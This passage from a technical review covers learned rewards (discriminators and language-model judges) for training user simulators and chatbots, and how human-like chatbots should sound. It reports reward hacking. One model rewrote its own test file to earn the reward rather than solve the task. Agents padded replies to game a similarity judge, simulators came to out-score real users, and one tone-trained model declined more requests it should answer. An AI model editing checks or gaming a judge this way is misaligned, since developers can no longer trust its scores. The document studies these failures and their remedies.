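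Suppose 10% of real users' messages are long, but the simulator initially writes long messages only 5% of the time. An ideal discriminator that uses only message length gives long messages a score of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05) = 0.67 and short ones 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95) = 0.49. With the cut-off at 0.5, every long message earns a reward of 1 and every short message earns 0. The simulator therefore maximizes its reward by writing only long messages, even though it started with only slightly too few.

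If the discriminator is fixed, these scores never change. If it is instead retrained once 90% of the simulator's messages are long, long messages get 0.10 and short ones 0.90, so the reward pushes the simulator back toward short messages. Neither Gul and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues had to know in advance that length would be the problem.

The training records for UserLM-2.0 fit this account. Gul and colleagues scored the simulator's conversations from each stage of training with the discriminators from every stage. The simulator's conversations came to pass as human with each new discriminator and continued to pass with the older ones, while each retrained discriminator identified conversations from earlier stages as simulated. They also tracked the gap between simulated and real users in message length and number of turns. This gap sometimes jumped and then closed again when the discriminator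 was retrained, but it kept growing when the simulator was trained against the fixed discriminator or the language-model judges.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports the correction in a task with a clear way to cheat. A model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns a program together with the file of tests that checks it. The reward comes from running those tests, so the model can earn it by rewriting them. When passing the tests was the only reward, the model stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the file. Damani and colleagues then added a retrained discriminator that compared the model's answers with demonstrations by another language model. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to almost nothing, probably because it had become common enough for the discriminator to use it to identify the model's answers. The share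 of problems the model actually solved rose from 20% to 60%.

About 10% of the demonstrations also contained cheating, and retraining pulls a policy towards whatever the examples contain, including their faults. An ideal discriminator would start to reward cheating again whenever the model cheated less often than the demonstrations did. The model's final cheating rate was 1%, which is better than the theory predicts, but the method might not do as well elsewhere.

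### Forgetting old tricks

A discriminator that trains only on the simulator's latest output can lose what it learned earlier. In the example with long messages, suppose the simulator responds to the first retraining by writing only short ones. If the next discriminator's simulated examples are all short, it will treat long messages as a sure sign of a real user and reward them again. The table continues the example.

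| Machine text the discriminator trains on | Long messages in it | Score for long | Score for short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting simulator | 5% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| After the simulator switches to long messages | 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| After it switches back, latest text only | 0% | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| After it switches back, half latest and half older text | 24% | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Keeping older text in the training data prevents the trick from earning a high reward again, but it also keeps the simulator from matching real users. In the last row, the simulator has stopped writing long messages, although real users write them 10% of the time. The discriminator still penalises long messages, so the reward does not encourage the simulator to start writing them again.

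Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested this remedy on Ye and colleagues' method. They kept a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons between teacher and student replies, and drew half of each discriminator batch from it. The stored comparisons replaced new ones, so the discriminator saw no more data than before. The student learned only from its new replies.

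They prove that the ideal score is again the logarithm of a density ratio, here between the teacher's replies and the student replies used for comparison, so mixing in older student replies changes the reward. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student currently does the reverse. With only new replies, A scores 2.77 points more than B. If half the student replies are stored ones, split equally between A and B, the gap shrinks to 2.01. A still scores higher, but a temporary swing in the student's behaviour has less effect on the reward.

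They also prove that stored replies make the estimated reward more accurate if they reduce random error by more than they add bias. Whether they do so in practice has to be tested. In tests with two students, three language-model judges and four sets of prompts, stored replies improved the score in all 24 combinations, by 1 to 2 percentage points on average. The combinations share prompts and students, so the 24 results aren't independent.

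In one pair of runs, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues also measured the discriminator's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the teacher's reply above the student's. Accuracy fell below 50% at only six of 748 updates with new replies only, and at one with stored replies. Below 50%, the discriminator scores the student's reply higher more often than the teacher's, so its reward may train the student in the wrong direction. Average accuracy was about 90% in both runs, so the students remained easy to tell from the teacher most of the time, much as UserLM-2.0 remained easy to tell from real users.

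The pool held only comparisons from the last 16 steps, so it couldn't guard against a trick that returns after a hundred steps. Gul and colleagues sampled from the entire history, which gives longer protection but keeps more outdated behaviour in the comparison. Neither group reports a test of how much history is best.

### How often to retrain

The discriminator has to keep pace with the policy, but papers differ on how often to update it. According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one discriminator update per policy update leaves the discriminator undertrained and its reward open to hacking. The paper instead makes several discriminator updates per policy update, uses stored examples, and caps extreme rewards. By contrast, *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*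 (2025) makes one discriminator update for every five policy updates during the first 200 steps, to match their learning speeds, and then adapts the schedule.

The two recommendations are compatible if the right rate depends on which of the two networks learns faster. A discriminator that lags behind can be exploited, while one that is far ahead gives every reply a low score, which provides little guidance, as Li and colleagues found with their dialogue agent in 2017. Ye and colleagues found that balance matters from the start. When they skipped the discriminator's initial training, the student ended up no better than one that had only copied the teacher. Skipping the student's initial copying also hurt, apparently because its replies were then too easy to recognise.

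### Rewards too flat to learn from

A discriminator can perfectly separate a teacher's replies from a student's and still not help choose among the student's replies. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that the usual training loss encourages this failure.

Suppose the teacher's reply scores 3 and two student replies average 1. If both student replies score exactly 1, the average loss is 0.127. If they score 0 and 2, it is 0.181. The loss is a convex function of the student's score, so for any average it is lowest when all the student's replies score the same. The loss does not reward the discriminator for scoring a better student reply above a worse one.

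The student, however, learns only from these differences. GRPO, the training method used by Gul, Ye, Cui and their colleagues, samples a group of replies to the same prompt and converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Replies with positive advantages become more likely. Four replies that score 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 get the same advantages as four that score 1, 2, 3 and 4, namely −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Razin and colleagues showed that ordinary policy gradient learns slowly from nearly equal rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the slowness but turns tiny differences, which may be nothing but noise, into full-sized updates.

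Cui and colleagues measured the spread of rewards within each group under Ye and colleagues' method. In about 8.5% of groups, it was less than 0.15 of the overall spread at that step, and in about 15% it was less than a quarter. These shares stayed much the same throughout training, and doubling the number of replies per prompt barely reduced them.

To remedy this, Cui and colleagues add a penalty to the discriminator's loss that pulls the sorted scores in each group towards the evenly spread values of a bell curve centred on the group's mean. Before computing advantages, they also standardise the rewards and raise their magnitudes to the power 1.5, which widens the larger gaps and keeps the order. The share of very flat groups fell below 2%, and each of those that remained consisted of eight identical replies, which no reward could separate. When they added 10% noise to the rewards, the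 best reply in a group kept its place 91% of the time, up from 80%. A larger language model judged the replies of a student with 3 billion weights better than the reference answer on 45% of prompts, up from 25%.

Forcing the scores apart doesn't ensure that they are in the right order. Even if eight replies are about equally good, the penalty still spreads out their scores, so that one ranks best and another worst. The students improved, which suggests that the small differences between the discriminator's scores usually contained some information, but the method doesn't check this.

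UserLM-2.0 may also have had a flatness problem. Its naturalness reward is either 0 or 1, so if all eight conversations in a group fail, they get the same naturalness reward. If a newly retrained discriminator accepts 5% of conversations and the outcomes are independent, this happens in 66% of groups. Only the coverage and ending terms then determine the update. This could help explain why the simulator improved so much at its task and became easier to detect.

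### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

If the starting policy learned by copying people, a penalty for moving away from it should keep the agent fairly human. Both Gul and colleagues and Ye and colleagues used such a penalty, with $\beta = 0.001$, but it evidently wasn't enough to stop agents from exploiting fixed discriminators.

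Damani and colleagues tested the penalty on the task with editable tests. Without a discriminator, the cheating rate stayed above 96% whether $\beta$ was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. With a retrained discriminator and the test reward, it was 1%. They explain that the penalty compares probabilities token by token, and an answer with a doctored test can reuse most of the starting model's ordinary wording. A discriminator evaluates the whole answer and can detect the few lines that doctor the test.

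In a second task, writing short stories, stronger penalties did keep the results somewhat closer to human stories, but they also limited the gain in quality. All these penalties are light. A heavy enough penalty would prevent the exploit by keeping the policy from changing, so the experiments mainly show that no setting tried both stopped the exploit and let the policy learn.

### Separate checks on quality

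A discriminator rewards resemblance to the demonstrations, so if the output also needs to be correct or useful, that has to be checked separately. Damani and colleagues multiply the discriminator's reward by a correctness reward, so a correct answer earns the discriminator's probability that it came from the demonstrations and an incorrect one earns nothing. On a bug-fixing task, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human programmers'. With the correctness reward alone, the model tended to rewrite whole programs.

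Adding the rewards worked about as well as multiplying them for fixing code, but not in the task with editable tests. Multiplying removes the points for passing a doctored test when the discriminator rates the answer as certainly fake, but adding does not.

Gul and colleagues add the other reward terms together and multiply the sum only by the basic quality check, so an obviously artificial simulated conversation can still earn 1.2 points out of 2.2. Multiplying by naturalness too might have kept UserLM-2.0 closer to real users. But whenever no conversation in a group passed the discriminator, every reward in that group would have been zero, and the model would have had nothing to learn from it. Using a probability, as Damani and colleagues do, avoids this problem better than using a cut-off.

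The discriminator's input also determines what it can check. In the story task, a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated during training. Damani and colleagues got steadier training by having a language model summarise each story's plot, style and tone and showing the discriminator only the summaries. However, the discriminator then can't detect any fault that the summary leaves out.

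Leaving out the context is particularly risky in conversation. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot's reward model to tell human messages from machine-written ones. When the reward model learned from messages without their context, training the chatbot with it led to replies that sounded human but didn't make sense in the conversation. They added examples in which a machine-written reply replaced the last human reply in a real dialogue. They also swapped the final user messages between pairs of dialogues, much like the scrambling from 2018, so that the model had to consider whether a reply fits. A discriminator can learn from both scrambled and machine-written examples, which correct different weaknesses.

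*CoRe* (2026), a method for generating video, trains its discriminator to rank good real videos above both generated videos and real videos of poor quality, such as those with unstable motion. The comparison between good and poor real videos remains informative even when generated videos have become hard to distinguish from real ones. A dialogue version would need human conversations that a person or another model had marked as poor.

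## Language-model judges as the source of the reward

A language-model judge needs only a prompt, whereas a discriminator must be trained, and usually retrained, before its scores are useful. The developer describes what to look for, and a general language model returns a score. In the variant that uses transcripts, the judge receives the agent's reply and what the person really said, then either scores how well they match or guesses which is real. Nobody has to label the data, because the transcript supplies the comparison.

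The results of two studies from 2026 conflict on whether training with a language-model judge's reward works. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) found that a judge's reward made a model worse at human conversation, and that fitting the human replies directly worked best. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's reward beat the paper's own version of direct fitting.

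### Scoring similarity to the real reply

Gandhi and colleagues trained a model to write the next line of DailyDialog conversations. They cut each dialogue after every turn, which gave 76,052 training examples. Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights, was both the agent and the judge. The agent wrote 16 candidate replies to each context. The judge gave each candidate a score from 0 to 1 for how similar its meaning was to the real reply's, and another for how much of the real reply's information it contained. The reward was the sum of the two scores. In a second version, the agent wrote some reasoning before it replied.

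The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. The other measurements went the opposite way:

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Similarity judge | −4.4 | 0% |
| Similarity judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Direct fitting | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Direct fitting, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

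The log-probabilities are apparently averages per token. If so, the untrained model typically gave each token of a real reply a probability of 2.8%. Direct fitting with reasoning raised this to 29%, and training on the judge's reward with reasoning lowered it to about one in 27,000.

The judge-trained agents wrote long monologues, repeated what the other speaker had said, asked needless questions and put several alternative replies in parentheses. Scoring replies for completeness encourages this, because a longer reply is more likely to cover what the person said. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the tricks and added a reward based on length, but the agent found others. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use in training.

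There is little evidence that the small judge was any good to begin with. On 50 examples, Claude's scores for similarity and completeness correlated with people's at more than 0.5. Gandhi and colleagues then chose the small model because its scores correlated with Claude's, also at more than 0.5. If both correlations were exactly 0.5, the correlation between the small judge's scores and people's could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

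In the human test, two annotators each compared 100 replies from every model with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and could declare a tie. They chose the more appropriate reply, which is not quite the same as the more human one. The 200 judgements per model are enough to show that the judge-trained agents failed, but separating 47.25% from 49.75% would take roughly 6,000. The case for adding reasoning to direct fitting therefore depends on the log-probabilities.

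A similarity reward doesn't always fail this badly. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained simulators of particular people, with GPT-5-mini as the judge in training and Claude 4.5 Haiku in testing. On replies to Reddit posts about personal problems, training on similarity raised the test judge's score from 20.4 to 23.8 out of 100. Their method, which also rewards the model for working out the user's beliefs, emotions and goals, reached 25.6.

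Wu and colleagues then had 111 people write their own reply to a post and rate three simulated versions of it. Of these, 46 rated the full method's reply highest, 34 the untrained model's, and 31 the plain similarity-trained model's. So the plain reward had raised the judge's score without clearly improving or worsening the replies in people's eyes. The human test left out models trained only by copying. Those models averaged 6.5 on the judge's score over six datasets, against 9.5 for the untrained model, and Wu and colleagues report that the models' replies were too long and often took the opposite side from the real user.

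### Fitting the human replies directly

Direct fitting needs no judge. Without reasoning, it is ordinary copying, which raises $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of the real reply $y$ in context $x$. An agent can't score well on this by being verbose, because the objective depends only on the probability the agent assigns to what the person said.

Reasoning complicates the calculation. If the model first writes a thought $z$, the probability of the real reply is an average over all the thoughts it might have had. Gandhi and colleagues maximise a lower bound on its logarithm:

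$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big].$$

Suppose the model has two equally likely thoughts, and the real reply has a probability of 0.5 after one and 0.1 after the other. The left side is $\log 0.3$, or −1.20, and the right side is −1.50. The gradient of the bound has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[(\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) - b)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big].$$

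The first part is copying, with the thought added to the context. The second is policy gradient, where the reward for the thought is the log-probability of the real reply and $b$ is the baseline. Thoughts that make the real reply easier to predict become more likely.

In one example, a speaker's cat has run away, and the speaker still hopes it will return. The model that had only copied asked where the cat went, which the conversation had already covered. The model with reasoning expressed sympathy and mentioned its own cat.

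It is unclear how far the benefit of reasoning extends. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of objective to two models, including the Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues used. On mathematics questions with short answers, reasoning gave the correct answers a higher probability than copying did. On long answers, such as written proofs, the reasoning shrank to 5 to 17 tokens and the results only matched those of copying. DailyDialog replies are short, so they may resemble the first case, but a simulator of people who write long messages might gain nothing from reasoning.

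### Guessing which reply the user wrote

Wang and colleagues object to rewards that compare a reply with a single real reply, because the person who wrote the real one could have said many other things. Their method, Turing-RL, is named after Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine passes if an examiner can't tell it from a person.

The agent is a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. It plays a particular user, either someone chatting with an AI assistant or someone commenting on Reddit, and receives a few of that user's earlier conversations and a short description of their habits. It learns first by imitation, then from the reward.

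The judge is a far larger model with 397 billion weights. It sees the user's history, the current conversation and two replies in random order, one real and one simulated. It rates from 1 to 7 which one the user wrote, where 1 means certainly the real one, 4 means it can't tell, and 7 means certainly the simulated one. For a rating $s$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

The judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 on whether it responds to something in the conversation, whether it pursues a goal this user might have, and whether it matches the user's style. The judge then subtracts penalties for copying text, speaking from the wrong person's position, attacking claims nobody made, and sounding like an AI assistant. The difference between the two replies' totals determines the rating.

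In one case, an assistant had explained where rain comes from and offered to say more about the water cycle. The real user wrote "is it safe to drink the rain", which scored 2.8. The simulator wrote "What is the water cycle?", which scored 2.0, mainly because the judge wrongly wrote that this user always types in lower case and often leaves out question marks. The judge had seven earlier messages from this user, of which five begin with a capital and six end with a question mark. The rating was 3 and the reward 0.33. If the simulator had asked the same question in lower case without the question mark, and earned full marks for style, its total would have been 2.7, the rating 4 and the reward 0.5. Small details of typing can evidently change the rating by a full point, even when the judge is wrong about the user's habits.

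The cap at 5 was a response to reward hacking in early runs, in which the simulator's replies came to look more human to the judge than the real ones. With the cap, ratings of 6 and 7 give the same reward as a 5, but the simulator still has an incentive to beat the real reply. If the judge compared two real replies by the same user, neither would have an advantage, so the rating would average 4 and the reward would average at most 0.5. A simulator that always got a 5 would receive 0.67. The reward is therefore highest for replies that look at least slightly more typical of the user than the user's own, and no part of it rewards variety. A cap at 4 would have removed the incentive to beat the real reply.

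A second safeguard penalizes replies whose length differs too much from that of the real one. In chat, there is no penalty if the reply is between 0.6 and 1.4 times as long as the real one. Beyond that range, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess, up to 0.4. A reply 2.8 times as long as the real one, twice the upper limit, loses 0.2, which is a little more than one point of the judge's rating. On Reddit the range is narrower, from 0.8 to 1.1.

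### What a win rate above one half means

Wang and colleagues recruited 360 people online. Each person read ten users' histories and, for each user, picked which of two replies was real. That gave 600 judgements per model in each setting. The table shows how often people picked the simulated reply, with 95% intervals. All three models were first trained by copying, and the second was then trained on a similarity judge modelled on the one Wu and colleagues used.

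| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.41 ± 0.05 |
| Similarity judge | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| Turing-RL | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |

If the aim is to be indistinguishable, the ideal rate is 0.5. At 0.57, people can tell the replies apart to some degree, but they take the machine's reply for the human's more often than not. Anyone who reversed their choices would be right 57% of the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) likewise argues that a machine's best possible score on the test in general should not exceed 50%. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people also took GPT-4.5, prompted to play a persona, for the human significantly more often than chance.

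A simulator that scores higher than real users is presumably exaggerating something that people associate with real users. The exaggeration may be harmless, but the reward encourages it, and the cap evidently did not prevent it in chat. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Wang and colleagues used as a separate judge for testing, also rated the chat simulator slightly above 4 on average.

A rate of 0.5 is also ambiguous, like a discriminator's low accuracy. The replies may be alike or, as *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) points out, the examiner may not be good enough to see the difference. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, as a control. It won only 23% of the time, which shows that their examiners could recognise a poor machine. In the chat half of the Turing-RL test, no model scored clearly below 0.5, so those results don't show that the examiner could do the same.

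The average win rate would be 0.5 if people were guessing, but also if everyone spotted the real reply in half the conversations and everyone missed it in the other half. The intervals in the table allow a rough check. Six people judged each conversation, so if they had all been guessing, the win rates of single conversations would have had a standard deviation of 0.20. In chat, the intervals imply standard deviations of 0.31 for copying only, 0.28 for the similarity judge and 0.26 for Turing-RL. People therefore tended to agree about some conversations, right or wrong, and Turing-RL came closest to making them guess. This supports the method better than its win rate does, but the pattern doesn't repeat on Reddit, where the corresponding figures are 0.23, 0.25 and 0.26.

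### Why the studies disagree

The two studies set up their judges and their comparisons very differently:

| | DailyDialog study | Turing-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 3 billion weights, same model as the agent | 397 billion weights |
| Judge's question | How similar and complete is the reply? | Which reply did the user write? |
| Knowledge of the speaker | None beyond the conversation | Several earlier conversations |
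| Safeguards | Filters and a length term, added as tricks appeared | Cap, length range, penalties in the judge's prompt |
| Agent at the start of judge training | Ordinary assistant model | Model that had already copied people |
| Direct fitting with reasoning | Both parts of the gradient | Only the part that rewards thoughts |

The last row matters most for the claim that a judge beats direct fitting. Wang and colleagues dropped the copying part of the gradient, which teaches the model to write the real reply, because training was more stable without it. The remaining part only rewarded a thought for making the real reply more probable. Their version did start from a model already trained to copy people, but the results of Kwiatkowski and colleagues on long answers suggest that the copying part of the gradient can produce nearly all of the improvement. The weak result is therefore little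 evidence for or against the method that Gandhi and colleagues recommend. Wang and colleagues also left their version out of the human test after it scored poorly with the language-model judge.

Their human test does include plain copying. Turing-RL beat it by 7 points in chat (p = 0.044) and 9 points on Reddit (p = 0.0095). These are the best figures in favour of a judge, but Wang and colleagues made four such comparisons, which weakens the chat result. The copying model had also learned from only 40% of the training users, while Turing-RL went on to train on the other 60%. Training the copying model on all the users might have closed part of the gap. More data can't fully explain the gap in chat, because the similarity-trained model had the same extra users and stayed at 0.50.

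That similarity-trained model also helps to explain the failure on DailyDialog. It was trained on roughly the same criterion, how well a reply matches the real one, yet it won about half of its comparisons instead of none. So a similarity reward alone is not enough to cause a collapse. The more likely causes are the weak judge, the assistant-like starting point and the lack of firm limits on length. The studies changed all three at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. A strong judge doesn't seem to be enough on its own, since the plain similarity reward of Wu and colleagues brought no improvement that people noticed. The simulators of Gul and colleagues also sounded less natural with judge rewards than with no naturalness reward.

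The findings are compatible if a judge is useful mainly for refining an agent that has already learned to talk like people. One could test this by training two agents from the same copying model with the same users, one on the full direct-fitting objective and the other on the Turing reward, and having human judges evaluate both.

### Checks on a judge

The simplest safeguard is to evaluate with a different judge from the one used in training. Both Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did this, and in the Wu study a third model, Gemini 3 Pro, also ranked their method first. Changing the judge exposes tricks that work on only one model, but it is less likely to expose a flaw in the instructions, because the test judges used much the same criteria as the training judges. If the criteria give too much credit for lower case and missing punctuation, every judge that follows them will make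 the same mistake.

Like a discriminator, a judge needs testing on cases with known answers, such as pairs of real replies by the same user. *Human or Machine?* (2026) asked nine models to tell human from machine speech in recorded dialogues. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people, and several called most of the dialogues human. Models judging text can do much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the real reply at least as often as the majority vote of Wang and colleagues' human judges in most conditions. *Beyond pass or fail* reports that GPT-5 was a more accurate examiner than GPT-4.

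Blind human tests remain necessary, but their design affects what they measure. Participants asked to choose the more appropriate reply may prefer a well-written simulated one even when they know it isn't real. Asking which reply a real person wrote avoids this. Including a poor simulator shows whether participants are paying attention, and reporting results by conversation shows whether a rate of 0.5 comes from guessing.

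The log-probability of real replies that the agent has not trained on is cheaper and harder to game. It falls when an agent stops giving much probability to things people say, even if each of its own replies looks fine. But it can also fall when an agent has improved. In one of Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, rewarding correct answers to mathematics questions raised accuracy from 14% to 38%, while the average log-probability of the correct answers fell from −2.57 to −3.55. The trained model was right more often, but gave the correct answer very little probability when it was wrong. A drop in log-probability alone is therefore a reason to look at the replies. When people did this on DailyDialog, they preferred the real reply every time.

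## What resemblance to human talk leaves out

A user simulator should talk as people do, even when they are vague or rude, because developers use it to find out how a chatbot handles real users. The DIAL simulators were useful because chatbots failed with them about as often as with real users. Users want an assistant to be helpful, truthful and safe, and resemblance to people is a good proxy for these qualities only where human replies have them.

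Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, make the difference precise. Let $p_H(y \mid x)$ be the share of people who would give reply $y$ to message $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be how much people like that reply. Suppose a model already matches people exactly and then trains on $r$, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from its starting point. The best policy is

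$$p_P(y \mid x) \propto p_H(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This equals $p_H$ only if readers rate all the replies equally. If 80% of people answer a question curtly and 20% thoroughly, and readers rate thorough answers one point higher, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained model answers thoroughly 40% of the time, which makes it a better assistant but a less accurate simulator of how people talk.

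To test this without machine-written text, Yuan and colleagues used Reddit and Stack Exchange answers that people had written and voted on. Giving popular answers more weight in training made language models worse at predicting new human answers than weighting all answers equally did. Favouring unpopular answers had the same effect, and so did assigning the weights at random, in all 40 runs. The worse prediction therefore comes from favouring some human replies over others, whatever the reason.

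### Claims that only a person can make

In Cuayáhuitl and colleagues' data, a chatbot scores +1 for the line about two jobs. Elsewhere in that conversation, B has read about 20 books this year, works as a stunt double and helps out a mother who, B says, "raised me right". Seven of B's eight replies describe a life no program has. A chatbot that gave all eight would score 8, the maximum. "I'm a program, so I don't have a job" would score −1, because B never wrote it.

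In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) measured how common such lines are. They took short exchanges from nine sources and asked crowdworkers whether a machine could truthfully give the reply. Some crowdworkers had to imagine a friendly humanoid robot, and others a chatbot from 2027. After discarding careless responses, Gros and colleagues had about four ratings for each of 880 exchanges. The table shows the approximate share of replies that most raters considered impossible for a machine.

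| Source of the reply | Impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| Persona sentences from Persona-Chat and its successor | 50% |
| Blender, a 2020 chatbot | 33% |
| Paid strangers chatting in character | 30% |
| Reddit | 20% |
| People discussing a Wikipedia article | 14% |
| People listening sympathetically | 10% |
| Travel and restaurant bookings (MultiWOZ) | almost none |

The paid strangers were chatting in a successor to Persona-Chat with much the same set-up. If 30% of replies are impossible for a machine, and such replies occur independently, an eight-turn conversation has a 94% chance of containing at least one. Even at 10%, the chance is 57%.

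These ratings are opinions about what machines can do, and many of the raters could not explain theirs clearly. But the differences between sources are large, and they depend on what the speakers were doing. When people talk about themselves, they say things that would be false if a machine said them, which seldom happens when they book a table. The problem is therefore most severe for a reward learned from small talk.

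### Whether people like a human tone

One might accept some false small talk if people enjoyed it. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, investigated whether people prefer language models to sound human. Their measure, HumT, estimates whether a text $s$ is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}.$$

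GPT-2, an early language model, computes the probabilities from only the first 300 characters of the text. "Hello!" gets a positive score and a piece of computer code gets a negative one. Four students labelled a sample of texts as human-like or not, and the scores agreed with their labels significantly better than chance. Human answers also scored higher than language models' answers to the same prompts.

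Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples, including five datasets that record which of two replies to a prompt was preferred. In all five, the preferred replies had a less human-like tone on average. The differences were small, and the largest was about 4% in the probability ratio, in PRISM, a collection of chats with participants from 75 countries. For greetings, the preferred replies were slightly but not significantly more human-like. The preference did not vary detectably with age, gender or race.

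Two of the datasets don't fit the finding's frequent summary, "users prefer less human-like chatbots". The replies in one are Reddit comments by people, and the preferences in the other, UltraFeedback, come from a language model. The comparison also can't isolate tone. In several of the paper's examples, the less human-like reply answers the question while the other offers to help or asks for more detail, so people may have preferred the first because it gave an answer.

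Yuan and colleagues tried a broader measure of human-likeness on two of the same datasets and a third. They trained a model on human-written answers and scored each reply by how much more probable it was under this model than under the original assistant model. The score ranked human answers above machine answers almost every time, but it barely predicted which reply people preferred. Among replies of similar length, it did no better than chance, and sometimes slightly worse. So there is some evidence that people dislike a human tone, but less that they dislike human-likeness as a whole. Neither result suggests that resemblance to human talk is a good guide to what people want.

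### Training the tone down

Cheng and colleagues then trained a model to sound less human. They used direct preference optimisation to train Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, on 500 pairs chosen because the preferred reply also had the lower HumT score. They call the result DumT. They also trained a control model on 500 preference pairs picked without regard to tone.

DumT's tone was significantly less human-like than the original model's or the control's. The table shows some results on RewardBench, which tests whether a model favours the better of two answers.

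| Part of the test | Original | Control | DumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Answering requests it should answer | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Everyday instructions, easy | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the training preserved performance, and the overall score supports this, but that score averages large gains and large losses. Some of these changes probably reflect style. In the mathematics test, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model that avoids "I" scores well without being better at mathematics. In everyday chat, the answers marked as better tend to be friendlier. The drop on requests that a model should answer is more worrying, because the control model shows no such drop.

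People compared how DumT and the original model replied to 500 prompts. They preferred DumT's replies 40% of the time and the original's 36%, which is not a significant difference. Those who chose DumT found it less wordy and more informative, or disliked a machine claiming to be sorry when it has no feelings. Those who chose the original liked its friendly, personable tone. A less human tone doesn't seem to make a model much less popular, though this test doesn't show that it makes one much more popular.

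### Tone is only part of human-likeness

HumT doesn't detect false claims. A model could lower its HumT score and still claim a career it never had. It could also raise its score while staying honest, since "You can call me Claude" gets a positive score even though it is true when Claude writes it.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in ten countries, who had just talked with a chatbot, what had made it seem human or not (*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*). The most common answers were the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than 6% mentioned empathy. An assistant that follows a conversation well is both more human-like in this sense and more useful.

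In a second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's design. The most human-like version had a person's name, an informal tone, varying response times and a warm manner. People rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the plainest version. It often increased engagement, an effect in the opposite direction from Cheng and colleagues' findings. Trust did not rise in every country, and a design that increased trust or engagement in one country could reduce it in another. Everyone knew they were talking to a language model, so a chatbot apparently doesn't need to pretend to be a person to gain any benefits of a human manner.

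Cheng and colleagues used English data, mostly about general-purpose assistants. They cite research in which people preferred more empathetic language for emotional support. How human a chatbot should sound therefore probably depends on the language and the use.

### What transcripts carry into the reward

A reward learned from transcripts usually sits inside a neural network, where it is hard to inspect. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, built one that anyone can read. They took 557 of Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, each with one human and one machine conversation, and had GPT-5 explain which speaker seemed human. They condensed the explanations into 32 traits. GPT-5 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait, and a logistic regression found the weights that best separated people from machines. The final reward uses 16 traits, including these:

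| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps replies brief and casual | 1.37 |
| Makes small typos, punctuates unevenly | 0.71 |
| Writes in lowercase | 0.47 |
| Sometimes gets impatient and ends the chat | 0.26 |
| Admits not knowing | 0.12 |
| Asks natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

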